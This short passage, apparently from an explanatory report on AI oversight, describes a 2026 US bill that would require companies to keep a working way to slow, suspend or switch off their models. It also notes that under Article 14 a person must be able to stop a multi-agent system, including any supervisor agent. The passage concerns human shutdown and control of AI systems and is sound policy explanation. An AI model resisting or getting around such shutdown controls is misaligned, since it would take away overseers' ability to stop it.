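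In the United States, Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in July 2026, after the Hugging Face break-in. According to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (Ted Lieu's office, 2026), the bill would require companies to keep a working way to slow down, suspend or switch off their models. It would also let federal officials order a company to disable a model they consider capable of catastrophic harm. The bill is pending in the House.

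Both the article and the bill concern people's ability to stop an AI system, and neither settles when one AI agent may stop another. An operator covered by Article 14 can let a supervisor pause worker agents automatically, but a person must also be able to stop the system, including the supervisor if it is part of that system.
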